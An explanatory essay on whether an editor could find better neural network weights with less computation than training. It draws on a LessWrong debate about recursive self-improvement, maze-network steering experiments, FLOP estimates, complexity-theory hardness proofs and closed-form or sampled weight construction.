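# Whether finding better neural network weights takes as much computation as training

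## The claim and what "equivalent to training" can mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them in many small steps, each meant to make the network a little better on a batch of examples. Large language models have billions of weights, and training one can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. But the trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can change any of them. Could an editor (a person, a formula, a program or another network) that understood a network well enough write better weights directly, or would every such editor have to repeat the work of training in another form?

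The question matters for recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI system that improves its own ability to improve itself. Early writers on the idea imagined a program that finds and fixes flaws in its own source code. On 6 April 2023, the user DragonGod asked on the discussion forum LessWrong, "Is 'Recursive Self-Improvement' Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?" DragonGod answered "largely no", arguing that training selects a network instead of building it from a plan, that the result does not have neat modules an engineer could swap, and that a better successor requires another large training run.

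A commenter replied that AIs could become very good at predicting what an edit to a network's weights will do, much as they had become good at predicting how proteins fold, and that building new reasoning functions directly into the weights then seemed at least possible. Another participant doubted this. Training computes gradient updates, the small changes to each weight that improve the network's score, and the participant argued that nobody could have that information "without actually running that computation (or something equivalent to it)". One would presumably also need empirical feedback, meaning the network's actual score on particular inputs. The reply was that predicting a protein's shape without simulating the physics sounds just as fanciful, and that people were already editing weights to change behaviour, with a link to work on a maze-solving network.

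Another commenter granted that editing weights might work but doubted that it would take less computation than fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods given more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight.

These three people do not quite contradict each other. The first said that something is possible but not how much computation it would take. The second named one thing that an editor must compute and another that it must observe. The third conceded the possibility but argued about the amount of computation, using fine-tuning as the baseline rather than training from scratch.

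### Weights, loss and one step of training

The smallest possible network has a single weight, θ, and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose it has one example to learn from, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. The loss, a number that measures how badly the network does, can be the squared error, (2θ − 6)². At θ = 1 the network outputs 2, and the loss is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. In this case it equals 4(2θ − 6), or −16 at θ = 1, so raising θ lowers the loss. A training step moves the weight a short way against the gradient:

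θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. With η = 0.05, the first step takes the weight from 1 to 1.8 and the loss from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

Training a language model works the same way, but with billions of weights at once. The data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the network runs on a batch of text and produces predictions. A backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, which contains one rate for each weight. Developers call the first long run over a huge body of text pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from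 the pretrained weights and repeats the same kind of step, usually on much less data.

A weight edit is any change Δθ to a trained network's weights, however it was found. A training step is therefore a weight edit with Δθ = −η∇L(θ). The dispute is whether there are other good ways to find Δθ.

### What the maze example edits

The linked work on the maze network leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not an example of finding better ones. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, took a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. He changed only the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input during a forward pass. He ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded the activations about halfway through, and took the difference. If the activations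 were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the difference would be (1, 1). The real difference has 32,768 entries. When Turner subtracted this "cheese vector" during later forward passes, the mouse often ignored the cheese. A second vector, which he computed from two mazes that differed in how high the reachable top-right square was, drew the mouse to the top-right corner.

Some networks could store such a change in their weights. If a layer has a separate bias (an additive weight) for every activation, adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing the biases. But the maze network is convolutional, and a convolutional layer has at most one bias per channel. The layer in question has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, so its biases can't reproduce a vector that varies within a grid.

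In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in the same network that track the position of the cheese. By setting a single activation to +5.5, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. But they tuned that value by hand on one maze, and Turner's team chose the layer for the cheese vector by trying every available layer and keeping one that seemed interesting. Neither method used gradient updates, but both relied on observing what the network did. The channel edits also gave only partial control. On 13-by-13 mazes, a measure of how readily the mouse walks straight to a chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven, and moving the cheese itself worked better than either.

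None of this improved the network at its original task either. Training had rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, so a mouse that ignores the cheese is worse by that standard. Weights are better only relative to some loss, and anyone editing them has to specify which one.

### Three claims in one argument

The exchange contains three separate claims. The repetition claim is that an editor must carry out the optimisation steps or something equivalent. The computation claim is that no editor can reach a given improvement with substantially less computation than training needs. The feedback claim is that an editor must measure the network's performance on data to know which weights are better.

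Whether the repetition claim is true depends largely on what "equivalent" means. If any computation that ends in equally good weights counts as equivalent to training, the claim is true by definition and rules nothing out. If only the same sequence of updates counts, the one-weight network is a counterexample, since dividing 6 by 2 gives θ = 3 without any updates. The version worth arguing about is the intermediate one, that any editor must compute the gradients or numbers from which one could easily recover them. This version could be false, depending on what methods people actually have for finding weights.

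Even if better weights can be found without an iterative process like gradient descent, finding them may still take as much computation as training. Consider a network with a single linear layer of 10,000 weights, a squared-error loss and 100,000 examples. The least-squares formula gives the best weights directly. Evaluating it in the usual way takes about 10¹³ arithmetic operations, most of them for multiplying every column of the data by every other. One gradient step over all the examples takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations, so the formula takes as much computation as about 2,500 steps. If gradient descent comes close enough to the best weights in 300 steps, using the formula takes more computation than training.

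Conversely, an editor might have to follow gradients and still use little computation, because it trains on only the few thousand most informative examples. It would run the same kind of optimisation as the original training, but for a small fraction of the steps.

Feedback is separate from both. An editor that proposes random changes, scores each one on data and keeps the best relies on feedback throughout but never computes a gradient. Some weights can also be found without feedback. Someone can write down the right weights for a network that should add its two inputs, which are 1 and 1, without any data or testing. The protein analogy mainly concerns repetition, since a program that predicts a shape without simulating the physics still had to learn from many measured shapes.

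### Counting the operations

The claim about the amount of computation needs numbers, and the standard way to get them is to count FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass through a transformer, the usual design for language models, takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of weights. The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that involve each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, explains that this is because the backward pass computes gradients with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs, and it needs the input gradients to pass back to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

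Training N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses this formula. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how performance grows with scale, still starts from 2 FLOP per weight per token for the forward pass and 6 for the forward and backward passes together.

The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding weights out of N, and a transformer also spends operations comparing each token with earlier ones, which take more computation as the context gets longer. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller formula in which these extra terms matter less as the network grows or the context shortens. For a typical network of 7 billion weights, with 32 layers of width 4,096, the comparisons add about 8 percent to the computation in the forward pass at a context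 of 4,096 tokens. At 131,000 tokens, they would take more than twice as many operations as everything else. The short rule is good enough for text of ordinary length.

Applied to a network of 7 billion weights, it gives these costs:

| Operation | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
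| Testing one candidate edit | 1 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

One fine-tuning run takes as much computation as 30 tests, which is not many for an editor who works by trial and error. This ratio does not depend on the size of the network, so a bigger network does not allow more tests. Shortening each test to 10,000 tokens allows 3,000 tests for the same computation. But short tests are noisy, and detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many tokens.

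A test yields only one number, the loss of one candidate, while a backward pass yields 7 billion, one for each weight, and takes about as much computation as two more forward passes. To get the same gradient from tests alone, an editor would have to nudge each weight in turn and measure the loss, which would take 7 billion tests. At a million tokens per test, that comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the computation used for pretraining. The second participant was partly right, because gradient information takes a great deal of computation to get by any obvious route other than the backward pass. But an editor needs only one good Δθ, and an editor who already knows which way to move the weights has no use for how the loss changes in other directions.

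### Cheaper than what?

If an editor spends 10¹⁸ FLOP on an edit to this network, it uses 84,000 times less computation than pretraining, and the claim that finding better weights takes as much computation as training looks absurd. But if the fine-tuning run in the table brings the same gain, the claim stands, because the editor uses more than twice as much computation as that run.

Using less computation than pretraining is too low a bar for most edits. Ordinary fine-tuning already uses 200,000 times less, which would have surprised nobody in the exchange. The fair comparison is with the fine-tuning run that achieves the same gain with the least computation, and finding that run deserves some effort. If a million well-chosen tokens work as well as ten million, the computation to beat falls to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is equal to three tests. Pretraining becomes the right comparison only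 when the promised gain is too large for any modest fine-tuning run to deliver, which is the kind of gain that people who worry about self-improving AI have in mind.

A claim about computation also needs a rule for counting preparation. An editor has to learn how a network works before it can edit it, and just reading the weights can take a lot of computation. Suppose the editor and its target are both networks of 7 billion weights, and the editor reads one weight per token. By the 2N rule, reading the whole target once takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as 233 of the fine-tuning runs above. To reduce this, the editor would have to pack many weights into each token or read only a small part of the network. With 1,000 weights per token, reading the whole target takes 9.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a little under a quarter of one fine-tuning run.

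Making the editor also takes computation. If making it takes P and each of k edits takes c, the average computation per edit is P/k + c. Suppose making the editor took as much computation as pretraining its target, 8.4 × 10²², and each edit takes only the 9.8 × 10¹⁶ needed for reading. The editor would then take less total computation than fine-tuning after about 260,000 edits. Pretraining the target doesn't affect this comparison, because fine-tuning also needs a pretrained network. But the same editor must work for all 260,000 edits, and if every new network requires a new editor, the count restarts with each network.

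## What complexity theory proves about finding good weights

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory any algorithm needs to solve a problem, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet. If finding good weights is hard for every algorithm, it is hard for every editor, no matter how well they understand the network. Theorists have proved several hardness results like this, but the results also apply to training, so they don't show that editing takes as much computation as training.

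### How theorists measure hardness

Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, meaning the longest it takes on any input of a given size. They count it as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that this time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If the time instead doubles with every extra bit of input, a 100-bit input takes about 10³⁰ steps.

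Complexity classes sort yes-or-no questions, so theorists rephrase the search for weights as one. Given a network's architecture (its pattern of connections, without the weights), some examples and a number γ, do any weights give a loss of γ or less on those examples? A method that always found such weights when they exist would also answer this question, so finding them is at least as hard as answering it.

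The class NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it took hours to solve. For a network, the evidence would be the weights. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most theorists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

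The class ∃ℝ, short for "existential theory of the reals", contains the questions that an algorithm can quickly translate into whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The evidence for a yes answer may be a number with endless digits, which nobody can write out and check. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) gives the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A fairly short formula expresses whether a given square is big enough, but mathematicians at the time knew only that the smallest side is between about 3.788 and 3.878.

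PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes NP, because an algorithm can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory. ∃R lies between the two. Most theorists expect all three classes to be different, but this too is unproven.

### A network with three nodes

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, written by Blum and Rivest in the late 1980s, studies one of the smallest networks with a hidden layer. The network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds give the right output on every example is NP-complete, even if the number of examples grows only in proportion to n.

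The proof turns an NP-complete puzzle, set splitting, into training data. Given some items and some groups of those items, the task is to divide the items into two teams so that no group is entirely on one team. For three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, Blum and Rivest create a negative example for each item (100, 010 and 001), a positive example for each group (110 and 011) and one more positive example at 000.

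Suppose the output node gives +1 only when both hidden nodes do. Both hidden nodes must then accept every positive example, and at least one of them must reject each negative example. The items that the first hidden node rejects form one team, and the rest form the other. If one node accepted 000 but rejected both 100 and 010, the weights on inputs 1 and 2 would each be negative enough to push the sum below the threshold, and together they would push it lower still, so the node would also reject 110. But 110 is a positive example, so items 1 and 2 can't be on the same team. Putting item 2 alone on its team solves this small case, with hidden weights (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, −1) and both thresholds at −½. Blum and Rivest add six examples on three extra inputs to rule out any other behaviour of the output node.

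A fast training method for this network could therefore be used to solve set splitting and every other problem in NP quickly. Accepting more errors doesn't always make training easier. Blum and Rivest report that J. Stephen Judd had already proved that training is NP-complete for some networks even if they only have to get two-thirds of the examples right.

An editor that is allowed to redesign the network, though, can sometimes avoid the hard problem. For example, training the three-node network is still NP-complete when the output node computes exclusive-or and inputs can take three values. But a single node that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that this network can fit, and linear programming finds the single node's weights in polynomial time.

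### Weights with endless digits

Nodes in modern networks output real numbers instead of +1 or −1, and for such networks Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that the question is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even with one hidden layer, three output nodes and examples made of 0s and 1s. But they chose the pattern of connections to make training difficult. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, point out that the same training problems would be easy if every node were connected to every node in the next layer.

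They then proved that training is ∃R-complete for a fully connected network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU nodes. A ReLU node outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The result holds even if the fit has to be perfect and the examples have only 13 different labels.

Plotted over the two inputs, each output of such a network is a surface of flat pieces that meet along straight creases, with at most one crease for each hidden node. In their proof, Bertschinger and colleagues place examples so that a perfect fit fixes the whole surface except for the slope of one strip, which serves as an unknown in an equation. Where several strips cross, another example can force their slopes to satisfy a sum such as X + Y = Z. The two outputs share their creases, so the proof can also force two slopes to multiply to 1. These two kinds of constraint are enough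 to encode every problem in ∃R.

For some sets of examples with whole-number inputs and labels, every perfect fit needs irrational weights. But real training stores each weight with a limited number of bits. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) analysed a more realistic case where the number of bits can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. With this limit, the training problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete instead of ∃R-complete, and an algorithm can compute an exact gradient in polynomial time.

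Doron-Arad and Mossel studied deep networks whose nodes apply a polynomial such as x². They proved that computing a single chosen bit of the gradient is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, which theorists believe is harder than finding one. In the worst case, gradient descent on such a network can't take even one exact step efficiently.

Other special cases are easy. If the hidden layer has more nodes than there are examples, and no two examples contradict each other, a perfect fit always exists. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best weights for any ReLU network of fixed size in which each hidden node feeds at most one other node. Language models don't have this structure. Choosing a better architecture can also be hard. *NP-Hardness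 of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden nodes is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

### Learning and pseudorandom bits

The results above are about finding weights for a fixed architecture that fit a list of examples. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) instead lets the learner return any program, not just a neural network. A hidden ReLU network labels randomly drawn inputs, and the program has to predict the labels of new inputs with small error. The paper's hardness result therefore also covers learners that switch to a more convenient architecture.

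If local pseudorandom generators exist, which is an assumption from cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all three-layer ReLU networks. This holds even when the inputs come from a normal distribution and the number of hidden nodes grows more slowly than the number of inputs. A local pseudorandom generator expands n secret random bits into a much longer string, computing each bit from only a few of the secret bits, and no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell this string from a truly random one.

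If an efficient learner existed, it could be used to tell pseudorandom strings from truly random ones, which the assumption rules out. Each bit of a string becomes an example whose input encodes which secret bits the generator would use at that position, and whose label is the bit itself. The learner is trained on some of the examples and tested on the rest. If the string came from the generator, a small network fits every example, so the learner must predict the remaining labels well. If the string is truly random, no learner can do better than guessing, so the test score shows which kind of string it was. For normally distributed inputs, Daniely and Vardi hide the encoded examples among ordinary ones, but the argument is roughly the same.

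*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that, under the same assumption, three-layer networks stay hard to learn even after random noise is added to the hidden network's weights. The hard cases are therefore not isolated points surrounded by easy ones. But an adversary still chooses the network that receives the noise, and a network trained on text may be nothing like it.

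Daniely and colleagues also describe an earlier polynomial-time method that provably finds good weights for two-layer networks when the inputs are normally distributed and the weight matrix is not close to degenerate. The method uses tensor decomposition, which splits a large table of numbers into simple parts, instead of training the network by gradient descent.

### Training has the same limits

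These proofs all apply to the task of finding good weights, regardless of method. If no efficient algorithm can find good weights for some network and data, then neither an efficient editor nor a training run of polynomial length can find them. The proofs don't show whether editing or training needs less computation when the task is feasible.

A closer reading of the theorems wouldn't settle whether finding better weights takes as much computation as training. That question is entirely about constant factors, which don't affect whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time. The editor described in the previous section uses 84,000 times less computation than pretraining, but both can belong to the same complexity class.

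Developers also stop when a network is good enough, rather than looking for the lowest possible loss. When they succeed, their data and architecture evidently weren't among the hard cases for that level of loss. Abrahamsen and colleagues don't know whether their result holds if a loss slightly above the minimum is acceptable, and they caution against treating the result as "an ultimate truth" about practical difficulty. Bertschinger and colleagues note that gradient descent can train networks with millions of nodes, though generally with no guarantee about the outcome.

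An editor starts from a trained network, an advantage that these problems leave out. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the network could have useless weights. But the theorems don't cover an editor that only has to improve well-trained networks, and worst-case theory can't establish whether the existing weights make that search much easier.

### Turning training steps into a computer

The repetition claim is about the steps of gradient descent, so evaluating it requires results about gradient descent itself. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) proved in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that predicting which weights gradient descent will pass through can be extremely hard. Their proof shows how to make training steps carry out the operations of a computer.

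Online gradient descent computes each step from a single example. Here it goes through the same list of examples, in the same order, over and over again. The main model in the proof is a support vector machine, a classifier with one layer of weights w. For an input x with a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is zero if y(w·x) is above 1, and it grows as y(w·x) falls below 1. In the simplest version, with a learning rate of 1, the update rule is:

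- if y(w·x) < 1, add y·x to the weights
- if y(w·x) > 1, leave the weights alone

This condition makes logic possible. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit that the machine has not computed yet. Two training examples are enough to flip a bit:

| Weight at the start | After an example with input 4, label +1 | After an example with input −2, label +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (false) | 3 | 1 (true) |
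| 1 (true) | 1 | −1 (false) |

If the weight is −1, the first example gives y(w·x) = −4, which is below 1, so the step adds 4 to the weight. If the weight is 1, the first example gives 4, so the weight doesn't change. In both cases, the second example then subtracts 2 from the weight.

The next gate is NAND, whose output is false only if both inputs are true. It uses two input weights and an output weight that starts at 0. One example lowers the output weight to −1. The three weights now add up to 1 if both inputs are true, and to −1 or −3 otherwise. The next example has −2 in all three positions and a label of +1, so y(w·x) is −2 if both inputs are true, and 2 or 6 otherwise. The step changes the weights only if y(w·x) is below 1, so it lowers the output weight to −3 if both inputs are true and leaves it at −1 otherwise. A few more examples reset the two input weights to zero and add 2 to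 the output weight, which ends at −1 (false) if both inputs were true and at +1 (true) otherwise. The gate erases its inputs, so the construction copies them first.

NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so Chatziafratis and colleagues can write any circuit as a list of training examples. One pass through the list runs the circuit once. Further examples copy the circuit's output back to its input, so the next pass runs the circuit on its own output. A circuit with 100 input bits can go through as many as 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, before it must repeat one. A reserved weight becomes positive only if a chosen state ever comes up.

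Deciding whether this weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard, as is deciding who can force a win in a version of chess played on boards of any size. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes and a squared-error loss. Both proofs rely on specially chosen and ordered examples, so they don't show that the same is true of ordinary data.

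### The path and the destination

Finding a good classifier doesn't require knowing whether the reserved weight ever becomes positive. With the usual small penalty on large weights, the loss of a support vector machine is convex (bowl-shaped) and has a single lowest point. In the hard instances, gradient descent gets close to this point and stays near it, and all the computation takes place in small movements around it. Standard methods for convex problems find the lowest point efficiently without reproducing these movements.

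An editor could therefore write down weights at least as good as those of gradient descent without knowing which weights gradient descent would have visited. Like the one-weight network, these support vector machines are a counterexample to the repetition claim if it means that an editor must reproduce gradient descent's path. The lowest point may also be hard to find for ReLU networks, but the difficulty of predicting the path isn't evidence of that.

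Linear programming looks for the best solution under a set of linear constraints. Its classic algorithm, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that these steps can encode any PSPACE computation, although other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. The paper's own result is evidence that the problem gradient descent tries to solve is itself hard, but only at extremely fine precision. At coarser precision, gradient descent solves it in polynomial time.

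Chatziafratis and colleagues show that even the path training takes is easy to predict whenever the loss is quadratic in the weights, as with the squared error of a linear model. Each training step then applies a fixed linear rule to the weights, and so does a whole pass through the data. Combining the rule for one pass with itself gives the rule for two passes, then four, then eight, so about 20 doublings cover a million passes.

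The one-weight network from the previous section works this way. Each step multiplies the distance between θ and its best value, 3, by 0.6, so after t steps:

θ = 3 − 2 × 0.6ᵗ

This gives 1.8 after one step and 2.28 after two, as before. It also gives the weight after 50 steps without computing the first 49.

### Counting gradients

Another branch of theory looks more promising as a defence of the repetition claim, because it counts how many gradients an optimiser needs. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin laid its foundations in their book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983). In their model, the optimiser gets information about the function it is minimising only by choosing points and receiving the function's value and gradient at each one.

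*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi, Hinder and Sidford, 2017) applies this model to functions that need not be convex, such as the loss of a neural network. The aim is to find a point where the function is almost flat, meaning that the length of the gradient is below some small number ε. If the only guarantee is that the gradient doesn't change too abruptly, every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² queries in the worst case. Gradient descent matches this bound up to a constant factor. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many queries in the worst case.

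A simple function illustrates how such proofs work:

f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + … + (x₁₀₀₀ − x₉₉₉)²

If gradient descent starts with every coordinate at zero, the first gradient is zero except in the first coordinate, so only x₁ moves. The next gradient also moves x₂, the one after that x₃, and the last coordinate doesn't move until step 1,000. But anyone who can read the formula can see that setting every coordinate to 1 makes f zero. The real proofs use more complicated chains and hide their directions so that an optimiser can't guess the next one.

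The bounds therefore apply only when the optimiser can't read the formula for the loss. They cover an editor that tests a network and computes gradients without looking inside it, but not one that has the architecture, the weights and the data, which together give the whole formula. Reading the formula may not help, though, because a language model's formula has billions of weights and nobody can spot its minimum the way one can with the chain. Counting queries doesn't measure how hard the formula is to use.

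Small differences in the information an algorithm can access also matter for training. Several theorists have proved limits on algorithms that learn only through "statistical queries", which return averages over the data. Daniely and Vardi note that these limits cover ordinary gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is, in effect, to run them step by step. His best-known example, rule 30, computes each row of black and white cells from the previous row by a simple fixed rule, yet the resulting pattern looks random. Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning in the essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He trained small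 grids of such rules by making random changes and keeping those that did not make the results worse, and suggested that training finds arrangements that happen to work, with no simple explanation of how.

Even if training is irreducible, it doesn't follow that training is the only way to get trained weights. Irreducibility concerns the state that a particular process reaches after a particular number of steps. At most, it would mean that nobody can predict the exact weights from one run, with one random starting point and one order of the data, without doing the run. Developers don't need those exact weights, because a run with a different starting point produces different weights that usually have a similar loss and would serve them just as well. Rule 30 has nothing like a loss, so it makes no sense to ask for a different row of cells that is just as good.

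Irreducibility is also usually a conjecture. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell in the centre column of rule 30 takes effort at least proportional to n, so he had no proof even for his favourite example. The closest proven result for gradient descent is the PSPACE result above, but it concerns support vector machines, whose optima are easy to find.

If Wolfram is right that trained networks work by mechanisms with no simple description, an editor might still never understand them well enough to know what to change. This is a claim about the networks that training happens to produce, and researchers can test it by trying to edit them.

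## Weights that can be calculated or written down without search

Some weights can be found without trial and error. If a network is linear, a formula gives the best weights directly from the training data. If someone knows an exact procedure for a task, such as adding two numbers column by column, they need no training data to write weights that carry it out.

### Solving for the lowest point

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of inputs. Put the inputs of n examples into a table X, with one row per example and one column per weight, and put the targets into a list y. The squared-error loss is ‖Xθ − y‖², the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient is 2Xᵀ(Xθ − y), where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. At the lowest point the gradient is zero, so:

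XᵀXθ = Xᵀy

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

In the one-weight network from the first section, X contains only the input 2 and y only the target 6, so XᵀX is 4, Xᵀy is 12, and θ is 12/4 = 3.

Gradient descent can be slow on this kind of problem if the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. The curvature of a direction is the rate at which the slope changes along it. Here is a loss with curvatures 1 and 100, where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values:

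L(a, b) = ½ · a² + ½ · 100b²

The gradient is (a, 100b), so a step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, b overshoots zero and its magnitude grows with every step. At η = 0.01, b reaches zero in a single step, but a shrinks by only 1 percent per step and needs about 690 steps to shrink a thousandfold. The best fixed learning rate still takes about 350 steps.

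A direct solution divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The slopes are a and 100b, and dividing them by the curvatures, 1 and 100, gives a and b, the exact distances to the lowest point along each direction. Finding the lowest point therefore takes one division per direction.

Most of the computation goes into finding the curvatures. In most problems the steep and shallow directions are mixtures of many weights, so the solver has to compute all of XᵀX. With m weights, this takes about nm² FLOP, and solving the equations takes roughly another m³/3. For the 10,000-weight layer in the first section, the total equals about 2,500 gradient steps. If that layer's curvatures range from 1 to 100, gradient descent gets a thousand times closer to the solution in 690 steps, which takes less computation than the formula. If they range from 1 to 1,000, it needs about 6,900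 steps, and the formula takes less computation.

Better iterative methods complicate the comparison. In the conjugate gradient method, later steps don't undo the progress of earlier ones, so it would finish the two-direction example in two steps. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), a theoretical study of how networks learn, uses this method for its larger least-squares problems, even though a formula exists.

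The least-squares formula doesn't refute the intermediate repetition claim, that an editor must compute gradients or numbers from which one could easily recover them. Given XᵀX and Xᵀy, one more multiplication yields the gradient at any θ, so the formula in effect collects the gradients for all possible weights at once. This is possible because a linear model's squared error has the same curvature everywhere. That constant curvature is also why a version of the formula can serve as one step in editing single facts in a language model.

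### Kernels and very wide networks

Kernel ridge regression extends the formula to curved functions. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training examples:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

K is the n-by-n table of similarities between training examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the fitted function from following noise. Solving for α takes about n³/3 FLOP. For 100,000 examples, that is a modest 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, but the table takes up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. Ten times as many examples would take a thousand times the computation. With one example for each of the 2 trillion tokens in the pretraining run from the first section, solving for α would take about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, compared with 8.4 × 10²² for pretraining.

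Very wide networks can behave like kernel machines. With suitable scaling, each weight moves less during training as the hidden layers get wider, and in the limit the output is linear in the weights:

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x) · Δθ

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, and g(x) is the gradient of the output for x with respect to the weights at that point. Since g(x) stays fixed, finding Δθ is linear regression. This is equivalent to kernel regression with the kernel k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′), called the neural tangent kernel. For such a network with a squared-error loss, a formula that uses gradients only at the starting point gives the result of training.

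But for a large network, this shortcut takes far more computation than training. With 7 billion weights and 100,000 training tokens, filling in the table K takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, even if the network has only one output. With the same computation, ordinary fine-tuning could pass over those tokens about 17,000 times.

The approximation also assumes that the network's features, the quantities its hidden nodes compute, change little during training. In a randomly initialised language model, the features have nothing to do with language, and networks of practical width change their features a great deal as they train. A formula that holds the features fixed therefore leaves out much of what training does.

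### Sampling the hidden layers

It takes less computation to pick the hidden weights at random, keep them fixed and solve only for the output layer. *Solving Partial Differential Equations with Random Feature Models* (2025) explains that these random feature models began as a way to approximate large kernel machines, and that fitting the output layer is a convex problem. However, most random features are useless. If the target depends on one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input, the weights of a random node typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 with that direction, so the node barely responds to it.

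Bolager, Burak and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling weights of deep neural networks*, use the data to choose better directions. For each hidden node they draw two training inputs, x₁ and x₂, and set the weights w and bias b to:

w = (x₂ − x₁) / ‖x₂ − x₁‖²

b = w · x₁

A ReLU node with this weight vector and bias outputs ReLU(w · x − b), which is 0 at x₁ and 1 at x₂. For x₁ = (1, 1) and x₂ = (1, 3), the weights are (0, 0.5) and the bias is 0.5. The output does not depend on the first input, and it rises linearly with the second once that input exceeds 1.

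The chance of drawing a pair of data points is proportional to the difference between their targets divided by the distance between their inputs. A pair whose targets differ by 6 over a distance of 2 is 15 times as likely to be drawn as a pair whose targets differ by 1 over a distance of 5. This places nodes where the target changes fast. For a deep network, the method passes the data through the layers already built and repeats the construction on their outputs. Then it solves for the last layer by least squares.

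Building a network this way with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 5,000 nodes, using 60,000 examples, takes about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP, nearly all of it for the last layer. Gradient training would use about that much computation in nine passes over the data, and it often takes dozens or hundreds of passes. Bolager and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of iterative training, and say their networks are orders of magnitude faster to construct.

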